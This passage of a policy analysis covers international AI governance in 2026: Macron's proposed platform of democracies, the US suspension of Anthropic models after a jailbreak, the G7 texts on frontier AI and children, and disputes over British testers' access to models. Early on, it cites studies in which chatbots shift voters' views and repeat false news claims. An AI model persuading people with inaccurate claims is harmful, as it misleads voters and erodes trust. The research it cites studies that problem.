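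Experiments suggest that those conversations can change minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked people to discuss an election with a chatbot that supported one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The effect in a real campaign is probably smaller, because the participants had agreed to take part and paid attention, which many voters would not do.

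*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Chatbots can also spread other people's falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 percent of its tests, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over that year, they went from declining to answer 31 percent of the time to always answering, so they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones.

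Macron was right to worry about democracy, but the labels he called for address only part of the problem, since they would do little about persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and labelled some as the work of AI. The arguments shifted opinions by about 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Viewers can learn from a label that a coup never happened, but people who find an argument convincing seem not to mind who wrote it.

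### Keeping frontier models from hostile governments

Macron called frontier models "the challenge that lies before us". He wanted to keep them out of the hands of authoritarian regimes and people who could threaten cybersecurity or society, but he did not explain how. A hostile government could gain access to a model in several ways, and each would need a different rule.

| Route | How it works | Rule that would help |
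|---|---|---|
| Theft | Hackers or an employee copy the model's weights | Security standards for developers and data centres |
| Disguised use | Agents open accounts under false names | Identity checks and monitoring of accounts |
| Distillation | Agents collect huge numbers of answers and train another model on them | Limits on bulk use; developers warn each other about suspicious accounts |
| Download | The developer publishes the weights | Limits on publishing the most capable models |

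The last route is awkward for France. Later that week at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Macron urged support for open source software and a preference for European technology (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). Mistral, the French developer he has promoted most, lets anyone download many of its models. That was compatible with his remarks at Évian as long as Mistral's models were weaker than the best American ones. If Mistral caught up, Macron's rule might stop it from publishing its best models.

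He would also have to decide which countries are authoritarian. Macron described the summit's partner countries as "other democracies", but they included Egypt, which the American research group Freedom House rates "not free". Freedom House gives the same rating to the United Arab Emirates, whose fund MGX leads the Campus IA project outside Paris. Part-owners of a data centre have no automatic right to the models running there, but their staff may be able to get near the machines. A serious rule against theft would therefore have to cover some of the investors Macron had been trying to attract.

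### His argument with Washington

A reporter asked whether France and the other G7 countries had pressed Trump to restore access to Anthropic's models. Macron replied that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to Newsday (2026). He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but criticised the order of 12 June as "strictly nationalist".

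The first half of that answer was shrewd. Macron accepted that the danger was real rather than siding with Anthropic, which thought the jailbreak too minor to justify a recall. This made it easier to argue that democracies should deal with the danger together. He also had reason to be polite, since he was due to have dinner with Trump at Versailles that evening, according to the Élysée's *Sommet du G7 d'Évian* (2026).

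His criticism was fair too. On paper, the order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but not a French hospital. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a user intends to attack a bank. The US government said it was concerned about foreign military intelligence, to which nationality is at least relevant, but that concern could justify restricting China and Russia without also restricting France and Canada.

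Macron also warned American companies that they could lose value if access to their models could be cut off suddenly. Foreign customers would hesitate to build on a product that might disappear. This argument is weaker in the short run, because a customer who wants the best model has no alternative, but stronger for a company choosing a system it will use for ten years.

The cost would also fall more on companies than on the officials who make the decision. A developer with 40 percent of its sales abroad would lose 8 percent of its revenue if a fifth of its foreign customers left. Its investors would care a lot, but a government that feared an attack on its banks would probably accept the loss. Macron's commercial argument therefore works only if the security danger is modest or there is a safer way to deal with it than a ban.

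Macron proposed starting with the security services. "Our relevant agencies must first cooperate," he said, so that governments could work together smoothly on cybersecurity. This was a sensible place to start because allied agencies already share secrets about hackers, and a few hundred vetted specialists are easier to approve than millions of customers.

#### More money for French AI

Newsday reported that Macron's fallback was to increase funding for France's own AI industry so that the country would not be left behind if cooperation failed. The report did not give an amount. Lellouche mentions a new French investment and an AI assistant for civil servants among that week's news.

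France would need a lot of money to replace American models. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, €1.3 billion of it from ASML. That was a large sum for a European start-up but far less than the largest American companies were spending. The French government could not easily close the gap because it had run a budget deficit of more than 5 percent of GDP in 2025. Macron also had less than a year left in office, so his successor would control most of the spending.

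The fallback is more realistic if it only has to be good enough. A hospital that loses access to the best American model for three weeks might manage with a French model a year behind the frontier. That model would be less useful to a security team trying to find flaws before attackers with better models do.

The two policies can support each other, since a country with a usable alternative can bargain harder over access. RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) reported that the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, took this view on the summit's first evening, saying the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence. Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026) reported that on 3 December Macron was still urging Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China.

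### The cooperation platform

The platform was the most concrete part of Macron's call, though it was still only an outline. Democracies facing the risks of AI would use it to agree common standards, share what they learned about threats to cybersecurity and wider security, and work out how to respond. Ministers would meet in September to finalise the work, and Macron said that "several leaders will come together as well". He did not say which leaders or where they would meet.

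Translations differ on how many countries Macron had in mind. The official English text has "a number of democracies", POLITICO has "a couple", and a Reuters video script published by the Spanish agency Atlas has "some democracies" (Atlas News' *X066-FRANCIA DECLARACIONES MACRON G7* (2026)). The script also has "a kind of platform", but the official text leaves out "a kind of", which makes the idea sound more settled than it was.

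dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reported that several democratic powers would begin building the platform. Macron told reporters that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon". But he listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, and none of them was about frontier models or the platform. At most, then, the leaders had agreed orally to keep working on the idea.

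Sharing security findings would be useful even without common standards. If testers in London discovered that a few ordinary-looking requests could make a model write working attack code, they would first tell the developer, so that it could block the technique. They would then warn the other countries' agencies, which could look for signs that someone had already used it against hospitals or banks. If the warning went out too early or to too many people, criminals could learn the technique from it. The members would therefore need secure channels and an agreed delay before wider publication.

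They would also need a rule for disagreements like the one over Fable 5. Members could promise to notify or consult each other before restricting a model, but Macron did not ask for that in his statement.

The platform closely resembled the international forum that Altman had proposed at lunch. Both would set common standards and could start without a treaty. Altman also wanted impartial expert analysis, which Macron did not mention. Unlike Hassabis, Macron did not propose that the United States lead, a large omission for a country whose companies make most of the models the standards would cover.

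September was an ambitious deadline. The G7 had taken five months to write the Hiroshima code, which was short and voluntary. Macron gave ministers only the summer to settle a new body's membership, purpose and first standards. They had time to agree on a short declaration of principles, but not on tests for frontier models.

### What he meant by regulation

Macron called for leaders to "mieux réguler" ("better regulate") AI, according to *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026), an AFP report carried by Médias24. *Réguler* can include standards, supervision and incentives, so it is broader than *réglementer*, which means imposing detailed legal rules. English translators have only "regulate" for both verbs, so his call may have sounded more like a demand for a law in English than in French.

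His words could support any of three policies.

| Possible meaning | What governments would have to do | Evidence in his statement |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Sign a treaty or pass matching national laws | He wanted international "regulation" but named no law, penalty or enforcer |
| Common tests | Agree on how to test models and compare results | The platform would "jointly establish common standards" |
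| Controls on access | Decide who may use a model | He wanted to keep models from authoritarian regimes |

Common tests fit Macron's remarks best, because they are the only one of the three for which he described a method. But tests would not achieve his stated aim in regulating frontier models, because they can show that a model is good at hacking but can't stop the wrong people from using it. That requires controlling access, as Washington had just done.

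Macron's position was closer to Trump's than the word "nationalist" suggests. Both wanted to keep the most capable models away from hostile states, but they disagreed about who should have access and who should decide. Trump's government had shut out foreigners, while Macron wanted a group of democracies to have access and France to have a say in the decision. Bloomberg quoted a diplomat familiar with Macron's thinking as saying that he planned to push for European access to leading models, which fits this reading.

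The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and separate from the EU, had already opened a binding treaty on AI and democracy for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States under Biden signed that month, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty requires governments to protect democratic processes from AI, but it lets them exempt national security and choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It would not have covered the order of 12 June, and Macron did not mention it in his statement. He cited the Global Partnership on AI as a beginning and said governments now had to go further.

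### France's record on AI rules

Less than three years earlier, France had tried to prevent binding rules for this kind of model. In November 2023, during the last negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing legal requirements for what were then called foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risks come from its uses, not from the technology itself.

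Mistral, then seven months old, had lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron, was a co-founding adviser to the company. A few days after negotiators agreed on the law that December, Macron complained in Toulouse that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. France still voted for the final text in February 2024.

A government-appointed commission of French experts also largely dismissed frontier risks as exaggerated and suggested that talk of them helped to justify barriers that would protect the biggest companies, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Despite these doubts, the commission recommended a world AI organisation to evaluate systems. Anne Bouverot, who helped lead the commission, later organised the Paris AI summit.

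At that summit in February 2025, Macron promised to simplify Europe's rules and bring them back in line with the rest of the world. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. In November 2025, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses. The EU eventually delayed the rules for most of those uses by 16 months.

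#### The charge of inconsistency

This record makes it easy to accuse Macron of hypocrisy. He resisted rules for powerful models when a French company might have had to follow them, asked to delay other rules, and spent the spring attracting investors to build data centres. He began calling for regulation once the most worrying models were American and the United States had cut him off.

The charge is partly wrong, because promoting data centres does not conflict with testing the AI systems that run in them. The 2025 request for delay also did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Le Hénanff could therefore defend Europe's AI "framework" on RTL without contradicting the government's support for the delay.

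Macron's best defense of his changed position is that an international rule answers his old objection, which was that European companies would pay for compliance while their American competitors would not. That disadvantage would disappear among the democracies if they all applied the same tests. The danger had also grown since 2023, when no public model could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos 5, so someone who thought the fears premature then could reasonably change his mind.

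That reply does not explain everything, because Macron had changed his position on the principle as well as on the facts. The 2023 paper argued that governments should regulate uses rather than models, and at Évian he asked them to regulate models. His view of French interests had changed much less. In 2023 he opposed rules that might hold back French companies, and in 2026 he supported rules that would mostly apply to American ones and give France a say in them. This self-interest helps explain why American officials might be suspicious of his second position, though it does not make that position wrong.

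### Reactions

Trump did not endorse the platform in his reported remarks, and his administration had rejected global governance of AI in February. Macron needed American support most, but the only evidence of it was his own account of a "broad consensus".

Company executives were more encouraging, though their aims mostly differed from Macron's. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia told POLITICO that the G7 and its allies needed to band together to beat autocracies in the AI race. He supports a coalition, but moving fast can conflict with the careful testing that Macron's platform would involve. Arthur Mensch of Mistral was wary of American-owned standards, which supports Macron's preference for shared control, although Mistral had opposed binding rules in 2023.

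French politicians talked more about independence. In the National Assembly, Xavier Albertini called AI a decisive battle that was going almost unnoticed, and pointed out that tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight (Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*). The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, had already proposed an "increased and open" European autonomy. The openness matters because a Europe that shut out foreign technology would have little to offer a platform of democracies.

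In discussing the executives' proposal, Brookings called for enforceable standards written with civil society. The same criticism applies to Macron's proposal. He described a body for governments, and his statement included no role for consumer groups, independent researchers or the people whose elections he wanted to protect.

Clubic's *Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA* (2026) contrasted the G7's talks on reserving American models for allies with China's plan for an organisation open to every country. China's offer could appeal to governments that were not invited to Évian, particularly since Chinese developers publish many of their models for download. A club of democracies can agree on security more easily than a body that includes China. But countries outside the club would have little reason to adopt standards they did not help write, and some could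 already run a capable Chinese model on their own computers.

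## What the G7 leaders agreed in writing

The leaders adopted nine joint statements at Évian, none devoted to AI. The main passages on AI are three sentences in a statement on economic growth and parts of another on protecting children online. Neither statement mentions the US order of 12 June, the trusted partners scheme or the cooperation platform that Macron described to reporters that afternoon.

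Kirton counted the words in each statement and the commitments, meaning specific promises of future action.

| Subject | Words | Commitments | Partner countries in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | 1,840 | 30 | Australia |
| Development partnerships | 1,369 | 33 | Kenya, South Korea |
| Growth | 1,299 | 16 | Egypt, Kenya, South Korea |
| Children's safety online | 1,011 | 10 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
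| Drug trafficking | 999 | 28 | Brazil, South Korea |
| Ebola | 824 | 11 | Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Ukraine, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific | 725 | 19 | None |
| Cancer | 713 | 18 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Migrant smuggling | 381 | 7 | Kenya, South Korea |

### The paragraph on frontier AI

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has three sentences on frontier models, totaling 106 words. Each is addressed to a different group of officials.

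| Who should act | What the leaders want | Conditions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors | To "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and consider productivity and jobs | In coordination with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and tech companies | None |
| The G7 cyber expert group | To "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" | "As appropriate" | None |
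| Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions" | "Further dialogue" | In existing G7 groups | None |

These requests require very little. Finance ministers can meet theirs by holding one more meeting on AI. "As appropriate" lets the cyber experts decide what to share and when, so a government could keep a dangerous jailbreak to itself without violating the agreement. By referring to "existing" groups, the leaders also avoided creating a new one, which Macron proposed the same day.

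The cyber expert group deals only with cybersecurity in finance, and its members come from the G7's financial authorities, according to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). It covers an AI-assisted attack on a bank, for example, but not one on a hospital. The leaders were mostly asking it to continue work on AI that it had already started. In a statement of September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early.

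They cited "recent developments" in frontier models as the reason for the request but didn't name any. They probably meant the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, which worried financial authorities, but the phrase is vague enough to include the US order.

Some press reports made the paragraph sound stronger than it was. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders had "pledged closer coordination" and would task officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders did ask for more information sharing, which is a kind of coordination, but they asked ministers to discuss AI, not to assess it. An assessment would normally produce findings that somebody could publish or act on. In the paragraph, "coordination" refers to how ministers should work with supervisors and companies, not to a common policy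 among the seven governments. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) was more accurate because it kept to the financial sector.

In the growth statement, the leaders also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". The call comes in a passage on energy and other commodities, prompted by the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so Trump could agree to it without conceding anything about Anthropic. Readers could easily mistake it for a criticism of Washington, because the United States had restricted two AI models five days earlier.

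Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the growth statement. Brazil and India did not, although both took part in the AI lunch. The statement is mostly about trade imbalances and state subsidies, so their lack of support is weak evidence of disagreement over AI.

The leaders' request for discussion led to a plan that went further than they had asked. Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, and the next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In such an exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis to find out who would do what. The G7 had not announced a date.

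### Recommendation systems and chatbots

The leaders were more specific about children. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) addresses several kinds of AI that people under 18 use.

Recommendation systems choose the next video or post a user sees. The leaders wanted companies to design these systems to promote age-appropriate content and reduce exposure to risks, and to give parents and children more control. For example, a video app might stop sending increasingly extreme dieting videos to a 13-year-old who has watched a few. The leaders also noted concerns about features that maximise attention and can become habit-forming, but did not ask companies to remove those features.

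The leaders asked for chatbots to have safety settings that are on by default, parental controls and "age assurance", meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age. They wanted this done "in a timely manner" but set no deadline. They also wanted age checks to protect privacy, which is hard because the most reliable checks tend to need an identity document or a face scan.

This statement includes a weaker version of the labels Macron wanted on AI-made content. The leaders supported the industry's "ongoing efforts" to show where content comes from, saying this would help children tell real material from fake. They did not mention elections or require platforms to display labels.

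The leaders' firmest language concerns sexual images of children. Companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures", and the ban on such material is a "non-negotiable principle" in developing AI. Even here, they attached no penalty. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation made enforcement the measure of success in *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*.

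In this statement, the leaders welcomed the principles their digital ministers had agreed in May, which cover age verification, protection from the design stage and illegal content, according to Dawn. They told the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026, whereas the paragraph on frontier AI has no deadline. The ministers put the subject on the agenda of an online meeting on 20 October, but the chair's statement that followed was about the other item, AI security (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

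### "Impartial evaluations and common standards"

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), an article written for the G7 Research Group, makes the leaders' agreement on AI sound much broader. It reports that they unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models. That would have been a remarkable result. At lunch, Sam Altman had asked for common testing standards and impartial analysis, and Macron called for common standards soon afterwards.

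The words are genuine, but they come from the statement on minors, not the one on growth. Bitter's quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, which says the purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". That would cover a shared test of whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, but not a test of whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

The leaders observed that science and policymaking "benefits from" these things, without deciding to set them up. Two sentences later, they promised to work with "relevant stakeholders" to support such research and evaluations, but they named no laboratory, budget or common test.

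France had prepared for this in May, when the G7 digital ministers' declaration announced French-led discussions on a scientific initiative to study the digital services children use. The ministers separately planned talks on comparing risk assessments for AI in general, but there too they committed only to discussions.

### Less than at Kananaskis, but on a harder subject

A year earlier, at Kananaskis, the leaders had adopted a whole statement on AI. Euronews contrasted Évian's nine joint statements with the "chair's summary" that Canada chose in 2025, but Canada had also obtained eight joint statements, by Kirton's count. The one on AI was far more practical than the Évian paragraph:

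- The G7 leaders set up a network of government experts to develop AI for public services and share tools that work.
- They launched a roadmap to help small businesses adopt AI, with a promise to sustain investment in support programmes.
- They told ministers to deliver a plan on AI and energy before the end of the year.

The ministers met that last deadline, producing the plan in Toronto at the end of October 2025 with 21 commitments of its own, according to Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*. Others will notice if officials are late with a named task that has a date, but they can't check a commitment to "further discuss" in the same way.

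Kirton counted 150 commitments at Kananaskis, of which 70 (47 percent) were digital. At Évian he counted 172, of which 10 (6 percent) were digital, and all 10 were about children's safety. If the three requests about frontier AI were also counted as digital, the Évian share would still be below 8 percent.

The fall is real, but the comparison exaggerates it because the 70 commitments include 22 on quantum technology. AI accounted for 48, or about a third of the Kananaskis total. Kananaskis was also unusual, while Évian was close to normal by Kirton's figures for earlier summits. The digital share was 31 percent at Biarritz in 2019, below 3 percent in Cornwall in 2021, and 7 or 8 percent in 2023 and 2024. These figures contradict Bitter's statement that the share had grown at every summit since 2009.

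The Kananaskis leaders also had an easier subject. Kirton found that only eight of the 47 commitments in their AI statement recognised any risk, and the statement never mentions frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticised that summit too. The Évian leaders at least acknowledged that frontier models were advancing fast and brought in people who know about cyberattacks, but they did not build on earlier work. Neither of their two passages on AI mentions the Hiroshima process, which the Kananaskis leaders had promoted and the digital ministers had praised less than three weeks before.

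The leaders were more precise about critical minerals than about Macron's AI platform. In their minerals statement, they created a "G7 platform for Critical Minerals Cooperation". They also aimed to reduce their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to below 60 percent by 2030, as quoted by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*. China dominates the supply of those minerals, so all seven governments wanted alternatives, whereas the dominant supplier of frontier AI models, the United States, is a G7 member.

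### How analysts judged the result

Chatham House thought France had achieved as much as anyone could reasonably expect with Trump there, but well short of what the world needs. It said the leaders had not addressed the need for stronger public "guardrails" on AI, or many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products are used on their territory.

The texts support that judgement. The leaders came closest to the second subject when they promised to keep looking for weaknesses in "critical technologies" and reduce "excessive dependencies". But that promise follows a complaint about subsidies and overcapacity, the G7's usual way of criticising China, and the leaders did not apply the promise to American AI.

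Trump's presence is only part of the explanation, though. He was also at Kananaskis, where the leaders agreed to dozens of AI commitments, mostly to encourage its use. The leaders could discuss AI but could not agree to restrain American companies or the American government. France had also left AI in general off its list of priorities, and the US order came after the envoys' main drafting sessions.

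Chatham House suggests that France could have published extra declarations with the other members and partner countries, without asking the United States to sign. That might have worked for the cooperation platform, whose first members could have signed a short text in June. It would not have restored access to Anthropic's models, because only Washington could do that.

The G7 Research Group was kinder. Kirton gave the summit an A−, although he recorded that the leaders made no commitments on AI beyond children's safety. The day before the lunch, he had argued that the interests of the US government and American companies were converging, and that both needed a coordinated G7 approach to AI rules. He later attributed the lack of commitments partly to America's technological lead, which left it to Washington to decide its position on common rules. His colleagues van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave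 the digital results 72 percent, or B−. They awarded an A+ for children's safety and an F for AI's energy needs, on which they found no matching text. They also gave the frontier AI paragraph a B for cooperation on assessing risk, which is generous because the paragraph contains only a request for further talks.

Bitter argues that the members intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation rather than choose between them. This is convincing as a description of government policy, since the EU was planning its own data centres while asking for American models, and Canada was doing something similar. It is much less convincing as an account of what the leaders agreed, because his evidence for sovereignty comes from the guest list and national spending programmes, and his evidence for cooperation comes from the shortened quotation about minors and the "as appropriate" request to the cyber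 experts. The texts do not support his claim that Évian made up in substance for its small number of digital commitments.

*Évian 2026* (2026), from Morocco's Policy Center for the New South, offers a third view. It describes a G7 of "flexible geometry", a club that stays small but works with different outsiders on different subjects. Support for the summit's statements fits this description well. South Korea backed seven, India three, and Australia, which was not at the summit, one. The growth statement also gives tech companies a part in the ministers' discussions, which supports the think tank's point that these companies have become political actors.

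However, it overstates the statement on minors by describing a move from separate national rules towards a harmonised framework. The leaders tied age checks to "respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a chatbot company may still face different rules in Paris, Tokyo and Washington. This flexibility made it easier for countries to sign.

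## July to September: model access and the proposed platform

Macron had said at Évian that he expected progress on access to American models within weeks, and on 1 July Fable 5 was back in service worldwide. The trusted partners scheme played no visible part in this. The Commerce Department had dropped its licence requirement for everyone, so no country or company had to qualify as a partner. Foreign customers are not known to have received any assurance about the next model.

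### The trusted partners scheme after the summit

In mid-July Bitter still mentioned reports of a US-led AI coalition that would work through a "trusted partner" programme. By early December no government seems to have published a list of members, conditions for joining or a start date. The return of Fable 5 had removed the allies' most visible complaint. A published list would also have made it harder for US officials to restrict a model again, since any ally on the list could have cited it.

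Under the US voluntary framework, the developer and officials also choose "trusted partners" to receive a powerful model early. No known rule requires them to consider foreign organisations when they choose.

Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 within about three months. Anthropic announced that the new model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and that it was working with the US government to include more American and international partners "as quickly as possible". Europeans therefore did not have access to the most capable American models on equal terms. Foreign security teams also started from a worse position than in the spring, because selected organisations in more than 15 countries had been able to use Mythos before the June order.

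Even a delay of a few weeks matters, because it can recur with every release. If a new version comes out every 13 weeks and foreign users wait six weeks for each, they spend 46 percent of the time a version behind. They still benefit when an American team uses the model to repair a widely used product. But the American team won't check software that a German hospital wrote for itself, so the hospital has to wait for its own access.

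### Britain's testers

The next dispute was over testers' access to new models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. Two days before the report, Trump had met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York.

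American officials wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). One official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The British institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June, so the policy was either newer than the official suggested or had at that time let Britain test models after the Americans had. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

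The need to secure US systems first is a reasonable argument for making foreign customers wait, but a weaker one for making testers wait. A testing institute has a small, vetted staff and reports what it finds to the developer, which can improve the safeguards for American users too. If the US review lasts 30 days and the developer releases the model the next day, British testers have no time to find a jailbreak before criminals can start looking for one.

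In June Lutnick had used a licence requirement and the threat of criminal penalties. This time the White House only asked, and the companies did not object, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a summary of the affair in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. An informal request was apparently enough after what had happened to Fable 5.

The White House reversed its position within about two and a half weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Reuters saw this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Коммерсантъ recalled that Trump had earlier said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

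The reversal allows companies to share their models with Britain but doesn't require it, and doesn't appear to cover the EU's AI Office. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" but expected another fight because the British government was preparing to call for international regulation. Britain has one of the closest intelligence relationships with the United States and, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government AI body in the world. If its testers could lose early access through an informal request, other allies had little reason to feel secure about theirs.

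### The UN meeting in Geneva

While the allies negotiated with Washington in private, the United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The discussion was public and open to all UN members, including China. The General Assembly had created the dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts.

Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU and its 27 governments. In his statement, published by the EEAS, he did not mention the US order or ask for access to any models. He came closest when he said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness".

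Viola mainly complained that governments were making decisions, or failing to make them, on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He wanted the scientific panel to give them independent, peer-reviewed findings instead. In time the panel could supply some of the impartial analysis that Altman had asked for at Évian. It would have been little use in June, though, because peer review usually takes months, Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and the panel has no right to examine a company's unreleased models.

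He also raised a wider range of harms than Macron had at his press conference. He warned that attackers could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses and that the industry was using more and more energy and water. He said the AI boom posed financial risks, and warned that AI could replace the artists and journalists whose work had gone into the models and who had so far not been adequately paid for it.

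The EU set a low standard for the meeting. Viola said its success would depend on how much it clarified the opportunities and challenges, and on whether participants showed they were willing to keep working together. They could meet that standard without agreeing on any rules, which is partly a result of including everyone.

### The September deadline for Macron's platform

Macron had said that ministers would meet in September to finish the work on his cooperation platform. It is unclear whether they did. No date, list of participants or communiqué from such a meeting has been found, although officials may have met privately.

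Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had spoken to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), published on 22 September. He may have meant Macron's platform or a separate Canadian idea. Either way, his remark suggests that ministers had not yet set up a body with much the same purpose.

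The nearest known equivalent came on 20 October, when the G7's digital and technology ministers met online. 春夏冬 reported that the statement on AI security France issued as chair left open the possibility of a high-level expert group. A chair's statement is usually the presiding government's account of a meeting, so it requires less agreement than a joint declaration. Four months after Évian, the G7 was still considering whether to create a group, and France had ten weeks of its presidency left.

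Such a group could share security warnings, as Macron wanted, but to set common standards it would also need engineers and a budget.

### Von der Leyen calls for a slower pace

In June von der Leyen had asked the United States to be a strong partner, but by late summer she was talking more about independence. On 27 August she told French employers that Europe "must not depend on other powers" for the technology its factories and services need (von der Leyen, 2026, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*). She listed "state-of-the art models" among the things Europe had to control, along with chips, data and energy.

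In her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, she set a different goal. According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), she said "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. The two speeches are compatible if Europe needs good models but not the best ones. They still suggest different spending priorities, since money spent on training a European model can't also be spent on putting AI into hospitals and factories, where she thought Europe could excel.

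More surprisingly, she used the speech to support efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces the phrase to an essay that Dario Amodei had published four days earlier. Amodei urged rival labs to improve their models more slowly and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. He also wanted the labs to seek an exemption from American antitrust law so they could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely.

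Von der Leyen was particularly worried about what she called "self-recursive models", AI systems that help to build their own successors. They could speed up development until new models arrive faster than anyone can test them. Suppose one model takes 12 months to build, and each of the next three takes half as long as the one before: six months, three months and six weeks. A laboratory that needs two months to test each model would keep up at first, but would still be testing the third when the fourth appeared.

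The steps she proposed were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of the speech's initiatives, includes a meeting with the main frontier labs about how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. She did not propose a law or a limit on how capable a model may be.

At such a meeting, the Commission could offer to tell the labs in advance which forms of cooperation it would accept under EU competition law, for example sharing safety findings but not prices. That law, which the Commission enforces, forbids agreements between rivals that limit technical development, with fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. A joint slowdown could break it even if Washington granted the exemption Amodei wanted. None of von der Leyen's reported remarks contained such an offer.

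#### From Washington to Ottawa and London

At Évian, von der Leyen had wanted the EU and the United States to lead together. In September she said the EU would work with Canada, the United Kingdom "and others" on evaluating models, verification, early warning and security. Mark Carney was in the chamber, and the Commission's list includes an offer to make Canada the EU's first associate member and to form a "tech alliance" with it.

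The American government had become harder to work with on this subject. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) reported that Trump had little sympathy for the technology executives' warnings. It presented von der Leyen's speech as a stand against him. American companies remained essential to her plan because they build most of the models she wanted to slow down, and she now proposed to deal with them directly.

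Eight days later, the news about Britain's testers exposed a weakness in this plan. The EU, Canada and Britain can share their methods and staff, but they can only evaluate models they are given access to. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to models on the European market, which Britain and Canada cannot do. That power would probably not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it.

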